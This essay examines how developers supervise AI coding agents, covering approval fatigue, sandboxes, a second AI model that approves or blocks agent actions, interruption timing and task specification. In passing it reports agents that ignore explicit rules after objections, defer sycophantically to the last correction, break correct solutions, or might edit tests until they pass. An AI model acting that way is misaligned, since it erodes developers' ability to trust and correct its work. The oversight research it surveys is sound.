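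Answering a question takes more effort, because the developer has to supply information the agent lacks. If the agent asks whether any other system reads the stored times, the developer must remember that the accounting system does, or go and check. But agents seldom ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the developer.

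Many of the questions agents ask are too vague to be worth answering. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers working with the agent in the code editor Cursor. The agent offered follow-up suggestions in 62% of its responses, but the developers replied to only 7% of these suggestions. The ones they answered tended to be more specific.

Correcting a mistake is the most demanding of the three because the developer gets no prompt to respond. They have to notice the problem, work out whether it is a mistake or just a step they don't understand, and decide whether to stop the agent or let it finish. Developers don't always act on the problems they notice. One of Kumar and colleagues' participants saw the agent doing something unhelpful and worried that it would break something, but waited for it to finish.

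The developer then has to judge whether the agent has understood the correction, and its reply is weak evidence. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study found that the agent tended to agree with whatever they had written last. One lost confidence in it because it would revert any change they called wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes agents that kept breaking explicit rules even after developers had objected several times. The agent's next few actions are a better test. In the bug fix, the developer would check that the agent had removed the conversion and any code that relied on it.

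Permission prompts don't cover the main reason developers step in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They did so mostly because the agent had departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Fewer had intervened because it was about to change a file it should not touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%), which are the cases a permission prompt can catch. Respondents wanted agents to pause at the kinds of points where they had seen agents go wrong.

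### How approval becomes routine

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the problem that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

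A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfectly careful reader will also approve 97. The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands is hard to interpret, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

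This looks like the vigilance decrement, but fatigue can explain only part of the result. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If those who read less carefully also got through more prompts, the decline within one person's session would be smaller than the difference between these figures. The testers were probably less careful than developers at work because they had no project of their own to lose, but a manual check still gives little protection if people miss most of the commands that are clearly dangerous.

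Developers have understandable reasons to approve commands routinely. Approving a command lets the run continue at once, while refusing it means more work. Most commands are harmless, which encourages complacency, and a mistaken approval may have no visible effect for days.

Many people remove the approval prompts instead. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any Python script, which is close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, where people stop reading the prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

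### Sandboxes and automatic approval

A sandbox limits what the agent can affect. The developer sets the limits in advance, for example by letting the agent write only to the project folder and contact only certain websites. The operating system enforces them, so a command that stays inside the limits can run without the developer's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a developer would see eight prompts instead of 50, and those eight should be more informative because they concern actions that reach outside the limits.

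The developer still has to decide on the sandbox's limits, but does so once rather than in the middle of a run. But Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured, and that tasks requiring access to the network or the host computer break the isolation. A sandbox also does not make the code correct, since an agent can completely misread the task while staying inside the project folder.

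Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without approval. A second AI model approves or blocks other actions, such as most shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might mislead it into a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer has to decide.

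In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, its model missed 17%, usually because it treated something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. It nevertheless made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

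Neither approach would have caught the mistake in the bug fix. Writing code that converts the stored times is an ordinary edit inside the project, so auto mode allows it. Running that code on the shop's live database might trigger a block, but no check during the agent's run would have flagged it if the code only ran after someone accepted the pull request. Automatic approval can take over much of the judging of dangerous commands, but the developer still has to judge whether the agent is solving the right problem.

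### Why experienced users interrupt more

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic reported this in February 2026 after analysing millions of interactions. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, while interruptions rose with experience from 5% to 9% of turns.

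One explanation is that interrupting replaces approving. Developers who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they turn the prompts off, they can only stop the agent by interrupting it. They no longer have to check every harmless command and can concentrate on moments when something looks wrong. With experience, they may also get better at recognising those moments.

The figures could rise without any change in how closely people watch, though. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of interrupting in any given minute. They will interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and nearly 10% of two-minute turns, so longer turns alone could account for the increase. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who have trouble with the tool may give it up before they become experienced. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces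 Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves.

Experienced users still interrupted only 9% of turns. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. So a better agent can reduce the need to step in, even if experience makes people more willing to do so.

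Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but in about 46% of turns users waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt.

### The case for correcting early

The best argument for staying with a run is that agents build on their own mistakes. Suppose the agent in the bug fix wrongly decides at its tenth step to convert the stored times. By the fiftieth, it may have changed three functions and written tests that expect converted times. The developer could have corrected it with one sentence at step eleven, but now has to find and undo everything that depends on the conversion.

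Failed runs seem to go wrong early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed runs of 40 to 100 steps. The researchers restarted the agent from different points in each run to see how often it could still succeed. The decisive step, after which the chance of success dropped most, came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' data, about 2.5 tool calls per minute, six steps would take less than two and a half minutes.

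After that point, an agent working alone could not recover. A developer who comes back later can restore an earlier version of the code and start again from there, but loses the work done since. A developer who stays can also save time by stopping a run that can no longer succeed. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work in the terminal, found that most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible.

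Software that corrects agents early has improved their results. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to examine each action before the agent carries it out. The model can allow the action, redirect the agent or pause for human help. It raised task completion by up to 14% on one set of test tasks and up to 10% on another. This supports correcting early, but few developers check every action as the model does.

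Developers who corrected every error would also often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem itself. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Developers therefore need to recognise the errors that the agent won't recover from.

Early errors can be the hardest to recognise. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automated tool that searches the record of a failed run for the decisive mistake. The tool found 54% to 57% of mistakes made around the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those made in the first fifth. When an agent goes wrong from the start, there is no visible change from good work to bad. A developer watching live also has less information than the tool, having seen only the beginning of the run rather than the whole record.

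The length of a run is also a weak sign of whether it will succeed, although some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants relied on it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of connected tasks, successful and failed sessions by the same model on the same step lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Failing agents usually stopped well before the time limit.

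The later part of a successful run may be less worth watching. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), between a third and more than half of the steps in successful runs came after the agent had produced a correct solution. In 1% to 8% of runs, depending on the model and tasks, the agent then broke the correct solution and never restored it. A developer could save time by stopping the agent sooner, but would need to know that the solution was correct.

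### Correction in real projects

In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested the argument with 19 developers, who used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects they had contributed to. The developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts but stopped it in only 11%. They stopped it 39% of the time when it took more than three actions, and 9% of the time otherwise.

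Excluding issues dropped for outside reasons, participants resolved 16 of 29. Those who divided an issue into steps, and continued only when satisfied with each, succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Participants watched the agent work live for most prompts, so watching is unlikely to explain the difference. The result supports checking the work between short runs more than interrupting long ones.

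Other differences between the issues and the developers could also explain why people who worked step by step did better. Participants resolved all five bugs that involved just the user interface, but only five of the 13 other bugs. Those who had recently contributed more to a project also gave the agent more expert knowledge about it. They succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they gave such knowledge and on two of the seven where they did not. People who worked step by step gave more of this knowledge, so they may have done better partly because they knew the code better.

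Task difficulty may have biased the comparison in the opposite direction. One participant gave the agent self-contained issues whole and guided it more closely through complicated ones. If others did the same, the issues handled step by step were harder, and the comparison understates the benefit of working that way. Developers also sent more prompts on successful issues (10.3 on average, against 7.1), but the extra prompts may not have caused the success, since a developer who is making progress has more reason to continue. Kumar and colleagues consider 33 issues too few for firm conclusions, and today's agents can complete much larger tasks in one go.

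*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. A language model found them in the logs of 20,574 real sessions. The logs show a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

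The 91% figure covers only mistakes that developers noticed and objected to, so it doesn't show that agents hardly ever correct themselves. It is high largely because the researchers' definition of an episode excluded mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer complained. *Failure as a Process* found such recoveries in 71% of successful runs.

The sessions provide better evidence about the consequences of mistakes. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. So in most cases, an earlier correction would have saved work without preventing any lasting harm. But these developers were there to object, and some of the mistakes might have done more damage if they hadn't been.

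Some of these corrections would have been unnecessary if the agent had asked a question before writing code. In 27% of episodes, it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those, the instructions had left out something important. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled.

Correcting an agent in one session may not prevent trouble in the next. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. This pattern could arise simply because some projects are more difficult than others. The sessions come from developers who shared their logs publicly. Many of them were early adopters, who may be better than most at catching an agent's mistakes.

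### Assistants that choose when to speak

If agents asked more questions, developers would have fewer mistakes to catch but more interruptions to deal with. How disruptive the interruptions are depends partly on timing. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built three versions of a programming assistant for *Assistance or Disruption?*. Eighteen computer science students each completed three small Python projects, one with each version. The first version responded only to requests. The second could also offer help or change code without being asked. The third added a moving cursor and status messages to show where it was working, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

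| Version of the assistant | Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | Awareness of what it was doing (1 to 7) | Time to interpret each response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds only to requests | 1.56 | 6.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| Acts on its own initiative | 4.61 | 4.17 | 19.8 seconds |
| Acts on its own initiative and shows where it is working | 3.78 | 5.44 | 18.7 seconds |

Students understood the assistant's contributions faster when it took the initiative, but the time they took to finish did not differ significantly between versions, averaging just under 17 minutes per project. Some unrequested messages only acknowledged that the student had finished a piece of code. These messages take little time to read, but they don't save the student any time. Showing where the assistant was working seemed to reduce disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically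 significant.

The assistant intervened without being asked 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged more often at natural breaks in the work, with 73% of interventions after they had pasted in several lines of code and 67% after they had run the program. But they ignored about half of the interventions that came after they had finished a block of code.

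Students who stopped typing were often thinking hard and preferred to try the problem themselves before asking for help, so a 30-second pause was also a worse time to offer it than Pu and colleagues had expected. They had assumed that an idle student was stuck or had little on their mind. Interruptions were less disruptive during debugging, which accounted for 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions, probably because a student who has just run a failing program is already looking for an explanation.

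These students were writing code themselves, whereas a developer supervising an agent may be reading its output or doing something else. The results still suggest that an agent should ask questions at natural breaks, such as after drafting a plan or when a test fails. They also suggest that it shouldn't assume a silent developer is free, since someone who has typed nothing for a minute may be working out whether the last edit was a mistake.

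## Leaving a run and coming back

A developer who leaves during a run doesn't have to watch it, but needs time and attention to get into another task, stop that task when the agent finishes, and work out where the run stands. Whether leaving is worthwhile depends largely on how long the run lasts.

### One 12-minute run

Resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and making progress on it again. Suppose the developer from the earlier example hands the sales report bug to an agent, and the run takes 12 minutes. Meanwhile, they go back to a half-finished change to the shop's discount codes. The times below are invented to show how the developer's time is spent.

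| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The developer sends the instruction, and the agent starts work |
| 10:00–10:01 | The developer writes down what to check in the result |
| 10:01–10:05 | They open the discount code and work out what they had been about to do (resumption lag) |
| 10:05–10:12 | They work on the discount codes |
| 10:12 | The agent stops, and a notification appears |
| 10:12–10:14 | The developer finishes the function they are writing |
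| 10:14–10:18 | They open the agent's result, recall the bug and find out what the agent did (resumption lag) |
| 10:18 | They write their first useful comment on the result |

Of these 18 minutes, the developer spent nine working on the discount codes, eight getting back into one task or the other, and one writing the note. The agent was idle from 10:12 to 10:18. A developer who had stayed with the run could have commented soon after 10:12, but would have made no progress on the discount codes. The developer who left also has to get back into the discount codes a second time.

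The discount code was as the developer had left it, but the agent had been changing the sales report. When the developer returned to the run, they had to remember the bug and also catch up on work they hadn't seen. Most research on interruptions is about tasks that don't change while the person is away, so it covers only part of what a developer does when returning to a run.

### How a goal fades

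Many later studies of interruptions build on the theory of memory in *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with each other. Psychologists had often assumed that people keep unfinished goals in a special store, from which the previous goal returns as soon as they complete the current one. In their theory, Altmann and Trafton give every goal a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does.

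Their formula for activation is m = ln(n/√T), where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is its age in seconds. If someone calls a goal to mind 15 times and then turns to something else, its activation is about 0.7 after one minute, 0 after four minutes and −0.6 after 12. In the model, a person normally can't recall a goal whose activation is below zero without a reminder. Activation falls fastest at first. It drops as much between the first and fourth minutes as between the fourth and sixteenth.

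These times don't carry over to programming, because Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a new goal comes up about every seven seconds. A developer may have thought about a bug for an hour before leaving it. In the model, a new goal also has to become more active than the old ones before it can direct behaviour, and the more strongly a person establishes it, the more it interferes later. So a developer who becomes absorbed in the discount codes should find it harder to return to the sales report.

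Experiments with short interruptions support both parts of the theory. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) tested interruptions of up to a minute and found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding ones. *Interruption of the tower of London task* reports the same pattern in another puzzle.

To recover a faded goal, a person needs a cue, such as an object on the screen or a related thought. They must have linked the cue to the goal before leaving, and the cue must be present when they return. Altmann and Trafton therefore emphasize the interruption lag, the short time between an alert and the switch, when the person can make this link. In the timeline, the two minutes after the notification were an interruption lag for the discount codes.

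According to *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* (2006), people resumed faster when they had a moment to take in visual cues before the interruption, but changing those cues afterward made resuming harder. An agent's edits could have a similar effect, for example if a developer remembers a bug by the shape of a function that the agent then splits into three.

### Attention left on the previous task

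The developer may also find it hard to stop thinking about the run they have left. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, calls this attention residue. Thoughts about one task persist after a person switches to another and impair performance on the new task.

*The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes two experiments by Leroy. In the first, 84 students did a word task and then assessed job applicants' CVs. Some were given a version of the word task that they could not finish, and half worked under time pressure. Between the two tasks, they judged whether strings of letters were real words. Students who recognised words from the first task especially quickly were probably still thinking about it. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure showed fewer signs of still thinking about it than the others. In the second experiment, with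 78 students, those who had finished under time pressure also assessed the CVs better.

Finishing the word task without time pressure was not enough for Leroy's students to let go of it. Leroy argues that finishing under time pressure gives people a sense of closure. Handing a task to an agent probably gives less closure, because the developer knows the agent may get stuck and its result will need checking. But nobody continued the word task after the students left it, whereas an agent keeps working. A developer who trusts the agent might find it easier to let go of a task that is making progress than one that has stopped.

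A short plan for the return may help in either case. *Tasks Interrupted* reports four studies of people who had to leave one task for another. Those who expected to resume the first task under time pressure had trouble concentrating on the second and performed worse on it. The problem eased when they briefly thought about where they had stopped and planned how they would resume. The developer's note at 10:00 could serve this purpose, and it also provides a cue that stays the same when the agent makes edits.

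### How quickly programmers resume

According to the blog post *Programmer Interrupted*, programmers who stopped in the middle of editing a method (a named block of code) resumed work within a minute only 10% of the time, but the original analysis supports a weaker claim.

Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, examined almost 10,000 programming sessions by 85 programmers, recorded in 2005. They counted a new session whenever a programmer had done nothing in the code editor for at least 15 minutes, and measured the time from the start of the session to the first edit. They excluded sessions shorter than a minute or without any edits, which left 5,175. The first edit came within a minute in 10% of these sessions and after more than half an hour in about 30%.

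The 10% therefore includes all sessions, whether or not the programmer had stopped in the middle of a method. Parnin and Rugaber had detailed enough records for 1,213 sessions, all from 12 developers at one company. In only 209 of them, the programmer continued in the method they had last edited. Programmers resumed within a minute in 35% of those 209 sessions, and looked at other code first in more than half. When programmers looked around before editing, they visited an average of seven methods or classes, and only 16% of these sessions had an edit within the first minute.

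Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as an upper limit because they could not separate time spent resuming an old task from time spent thinking about a new one. A programmer who appeared to be on a break may also have been working in another program. The first edit is an even poorer sign of progress when a developer is supervising an agent, because the developer can do useful work for half an hour without changing any code. Still, the study shows that programmers usually look around before they continue, which fits the theory that they need cues.

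Programmers also leave themselves cues for resuming work. DeLine and Parnin surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010) and found that they relied heavily on notes. In their follow-up experiment, developers who also had an automatic record of their recent activity completed their tasks at twice the success rate of those with notes alone. An agent's log is a similar record, but it covers the agent's activity, so it can help the developer see what changed but not what they had meant to check.

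### Notifications and lost time

People who answer a notification are often away for much longer than they expect. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged how 27 Microsoft employees, some of them developers, used their computers over two weeks. After switching to email, people took an average of nine and a half minutes to open any of the programs they had been using. If they had switched within 15 seconds of the alert, they took another 16 and a half minutes to get back to what they had been doing. For instant messages, the averages were eight and 11 minutes, respectively.

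A few very long absences probably account for much of these averages. The 16.5-minute average has a standard deviation of more than 27 minutes, and in 27% of cases, two hours after people began to return, they still had not resumed work in the window they had been using. The logs don't record whether they had lost their place or decided that something else was more important. The participants seemed largely unaware of how long they had been gone.

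People returned significantly sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to windows hidden behind others. Keeping the agent's window in view could therefore help a developer return to a run sooner, but they might also keep glancing at it and get less done on the other task.

How quickly people resumed a task also depended on how long they had spent on it before leaving. Those who had spent between 5 and 30 minutes on it usually resumed within 5 to 15 minutes of starting to return. Those who had spent less than 5 minutes had a 10% chance of not resuming within two hours. A developer who starts a new task during a short run may have spent only a few minutes on it when the notification appears, so they may be slow to resume it after dealing with the agent.

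But interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager and answer three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a supervisor contacted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message, with questions about human resources in one set and unrelated matters in the other.

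| Interruptions | Time on the emails, in minutes | Stress (1 to 20) | Frustration (1 to 20) | Effort (1 to 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Questions on the same topic | 20.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Questions on other topics | 20.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

Participants finished the emails faster when they were interrupted, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly less. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. Whether the questions concerned the same topic made little difference.

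Answering a simple email requires little memory of the one before, so these participants had less to recall after an interruption than a programmer would. The sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, too short to show whether people could keep up the pace. But the experiment shows that switching can cause strain that completion times don't reflect. A developer who alternates between agent runs and other work might finish as much as before but feel more tired at the end of the day.

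Interruptions may do more harm to the reading that supervision requires. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach (2024) interrupted 20 computer science students while they wrote, read and reviewed code. Students took significantly longer to understand code when someone in authority interrupted them on screen. Some combinations of on-screen and in-person interruptions also affected how long they spent reviewing code. The students reported more stress when interrupted in person, although wristband measurements indicated less. With so few students and so many combinations, the study is better evidence that the effects vary than of how large they are.

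### Switches people choose

A notification forces the developer to switch tasks, but leaving a run is usually the developer's own choice. A chosen switch may be less disruptive because the developer can wait for a convenient moment. In a survey of 132 software professionals, 81% considered outside interruptions more disruptive than switches they chose themselves.

*Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) reports this survey and compares the answers with the task records of 17 professional developers, using 100 interruptions for each. In all five kinds of work studied, developers stayed away longer or switched between more other tasks before returning when they had chosen to switch. In programming and testing, they did both.

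The records suggest that one chosen switch easily leads to others, and they show longer absences from programming when developers switched to a different project. These results don't show that a chosen switch makes it harder to resume, because time away and the number of other tasks describe the absence rather than the effort of getting back into the work. The most common reason survey respondents gave for an unplanned switch was an obstacle that blocked their task, which is a good reason to stay away until the obstacle is gone. A developer waiting for an agent is in a similar position, with nothing to do on the task until the run ends.

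There is little evidence that choosing when to leave a task shortens the time it takes to resume it. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people who didn't answer an email alert at once waited an average of seven and a half minutes, and finished paragraphs at a higher rate during that time than before the alert. But they took almost as long to resume afterward as people who had switched immediately (just under 16 minutes, compared with 16 and a half). Altmann and Trafton cite one earlier experiment in which control over the timing made no difference and another in which it helped.

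A developer can gain some control by muting the agent's notifications and checking on it after finishing another task. They lose little if the agent has finished its work and nobody needs the result yet. But if the agent has stopped to ask a question, the run makes no progress until they look.

### The "semi-async valley of death"

In the timeline, the developer spent five minutes writing a note and switching to the discount codes, which left seven minutes for work before the 12-minute run ended. With the same preparation, an hour-long run would leave 55 minutes, but a three-minute run would end before the developer had made any progress. A developer who waits only a few seconds has no reason to start thinking about anything else.

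Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, calls the range between quick responses and long runs the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". The term appears in its description of a bug-finding agent for its code editor, which it wanted to be fast enough not to interrupt developers' train of thought. Graphcoder's *Bridging the semi-async valley of death* credits the phrase to swyx, a developer and writer, and gives rough limits. Developers stay focused when a response takes under five seconds, and they leave and come back when a run takes several minutes. In between, they watch a spinner, unable to concentrate on the task or turn to another. Both companies sell tools meant to solve this problem, so these limits are a vendor's view of how developers behave.

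The research on interruptions supports a more gradual version of the argument than a sudden loss of concentration after five seconds. Monk and colleagues found that participants took longer to resume a task as the interruption lengthened within the first minute, and in the memory model, goals fade continuously. However, those participants were doing another task during the interruption, whereas a developer who simply waits can keep thinking about the same problem.

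The absences that Iqbal and Horvitz recorded help explain why runs of a few minutes are awkward. If a developer checks email during a two-minute run and stays away for the average of nine and a half minutes, the agent is idle for most of that time. How long a run must be to make switching worthwhile is harder to determine. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues report that in their earlier studies, the length of an interruption had no significant effect on how long developers took to complete the interrupted task. A familiar task that needs little thought may be worth picking up for five minutes, but a difficult one may not be worth picking up for 20.

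Developers can use a wait of a few minutes without switching tasks, by reading what the agent has already changed or thinking about which cases the tests leave out. They can also rest, which helped people in the vigilance experiments. A wait like this is wasted mainly when the developer has nothing useful left to do on the task and doesn't need a break.

About 40% of the requests in Zhu and colleagues' data were this short, taking between 38 seconds and 6.4 minutes. The developer also doesn't know at the start how long a run will take. They might expect a 30-second run and still be waiting after five minutes, or start another task just before the agent finishes. A reliable estimate of the remaining time would help them decide whether to wait or switch tasks, even if the run were no faster.

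### Faster models

One remedy is to shorten runs until the developer has no reason to leave. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* presents two models that search a project for relevant code. The company reports that they search as well as leading models in about a tenth of the time. Its coding model SWE-1.5 produces up to 950 tokens per second, which Cognition says is 13 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

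Such a model would shorten a run by less than a factor of 13, because the agent also has to wait for its tools. If tools took up 60% of the 12-minute run, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' data, they would account for 7.2 minutes and the model for 4.8. Generating text 13 times as fast would cut the model's time to about 0.4 minutes and the whole run to 7.6. Runs with few slow commands would speed up much more, and faster code search also saves some of the time spent on tools. But an agent that has to wait for a seven-minute test suite can't respond within seconds, however fast the model is. Graphcoder also argues that faster models alone won't get developers out of the valley.

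Speed doesn't make supervision easier, either. At 950 tokens per second, an agent's output appears about 180 times as fast as an average adult reads, so a developer who stays with the run can't follow it step by step. They keep their train of thought but have to check the changes afterward. Faster models may also be weaker. When Cognition's staff tried existing models for the bug-finding agent, the ones that were good enough were too slow and expensive, so the company trained its own. A quick run that needs two corrections could take more of the developer's time than a slower run that needs none.

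### Longer unattended runs

The opposite remedy is to make runs long enough for the developer to focus on something else. In *Lean Into the Latency* (2026), coreyja, a developer who works this way, recommends accepting runs of about 30 minutes and planning the day around handing over tasks, rather than paying extra for fast modes. If nobody is waiting for the agent, an ordinary model, or even one running on the developer's own computer, may be fast enough.

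Runs can now be much longer than that. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says Claude Fable 5 is the first model he would trust to run overnight. He has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, but this is one person's judgment in an article by the company that makes the model. It shows that developers at the leading edge are trying such runs, but it doesn't show how often the results are good.

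During a longer run, switching takes up a smaller share of the developer's time away, but the developer has more to reconstruct afterward. Someone who comes back the next morning has pursued many other goals and may remember little of what they meant to check. They also have more of the agent's work to catch up on. An agent that misunderstood the task in the first ten minutes may have built on the mistake all night, while one that stopped at that point to ask a question will have made almost no progress.

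Some work also can't be left to the agent for that long. coreyja still works synchronously on user interfaces and on problems that aren't yet well understood, and switches to asynchronous work once the request is clear. During the synchronous work, the developer decides what they want by reacting to what the agent produces, so waiting half an hour between reactions would slow them down even if the agent made no mistakes.

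Small jobs present a different problem because a three-minute bug fix doesn't give the developer enough time away to do other work. The developer can start other agents while waiting, but that means switching among several runs. They can also give one agent ten small fixes at once, which leaves enough time for other work but requires them to recall ten bugs when they return.

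## Writing instructions before a run and reviewing code after it

A developer who leaves during a run can't add the sentence about the accounting system when the agent needs it. They have to write it down before the run or notice from the finished code that the agent didn't have it. Asynchronous work therefore takes less effort during a run but more before it, when the developer has to foresee what the agent might get wrong, and after it, when they have to check what it did.

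Some developers put more effort into the start of a run than into reviewing the code afterward. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while they worked out what the request meant, and most read the agent's plan carefully. Their attention dropped once the agent began writing code. At the end, they checked that the new spreadsheet looked right and mostly ignored the script. In a survey straight afterward, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. A study of four people doing one small task can't show how common this habit is, but it would be riskier after an asynchronous run, when the developer hasn't seen any of the code before.

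### From a vague request to a task

In the earlier example, the developer might have written only "The monthly sales report is missing some orders, please fix" in the issue tracker. An agent can start work from this instruction, but *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an instruction omits a constraint, the agent may infer a requirement that nobody intended. In the example, the agent inferred that it should convert every stored time.

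A version that an agent could carry out alone might look like this:

| Part of the task | What the developer writes |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | The monthly report counts each order in the month when the customer placed it, by New York time. |
| Limits | Leave the stored times alone, because the accounting system reads them too. Add no new libraries. |
| Files the agent may change | The file that sets the report's dates, and the test file that belongs to it. |
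| Acceptance tests | An order from 9 p.m. on 31 January appears only in January's report. An order from 9 p.m. on 31 December appears only in December's. An order from 12:30 a.m. on 1 August appears only in August's. All existing tests still pass. |
| Stopping condition | Open a pull request when every test passes. If the fix needs another file, or the same test fails three times, stop and explain why. |

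The December test checks that the agent fixes the start of the month as well as the end. The old report also starts each month at midnight UTC, so January's report includes orders from the evening of 31 December. If the agent moved only the end of the month, those orders would appear in both the December and January reports. The August test checks that the function handles daylight saving time. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter but four in summer, so a function that always subtracts five hours would pass both winter tests but put the August order in July.

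The list of files and the stopping condition limit the damage from an agent's mistake. An automatic check can reject any pull request that changes files not on the list. Stopping after three failures keeps the agent from working around the problem for hours or changing the test until it passes.

This is a lot of writing for a fix to one function, and a developer who stayed with the run could have written two sentences. But writing the task carefully may also make the review easier. In Balepur, Baumler and colleagues' *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 27 students built a small web game with a coding agent and then answered questions about their code. Those who translated some of the requirements into technical terms scored 74% on average, compared with 65% for those who pasted requirements in unchanged. The two groups had scored similarly on an earlier test of web programming knowledge. But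 only nine students translated anything, and they may simply have been more interested in how the code worked.

### Intent that shows only in the result

Even the longer task leaves open whether old reports should change. After the fix, the developer runs last December's report again and gets a different total from the one the shop's owner already has. The developer had no reason to think about that question until there was a corrected report to compare with the old one.

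Instructions can contain only what the developer knows, has decided and remembers to mention. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes asking an agent for a blog post about the previous two weeks of work. One draft covered only a single incident, the next was too narrow in a different way, and a third argued from the data like a thesis when Meiklejohn wanted an offhand observation. The published version was roughly the fifth attempt. Meiklejohn could have asked for an offhand tone in the first request, but that is easier to think of after reading a draft that sounds like a thesis.

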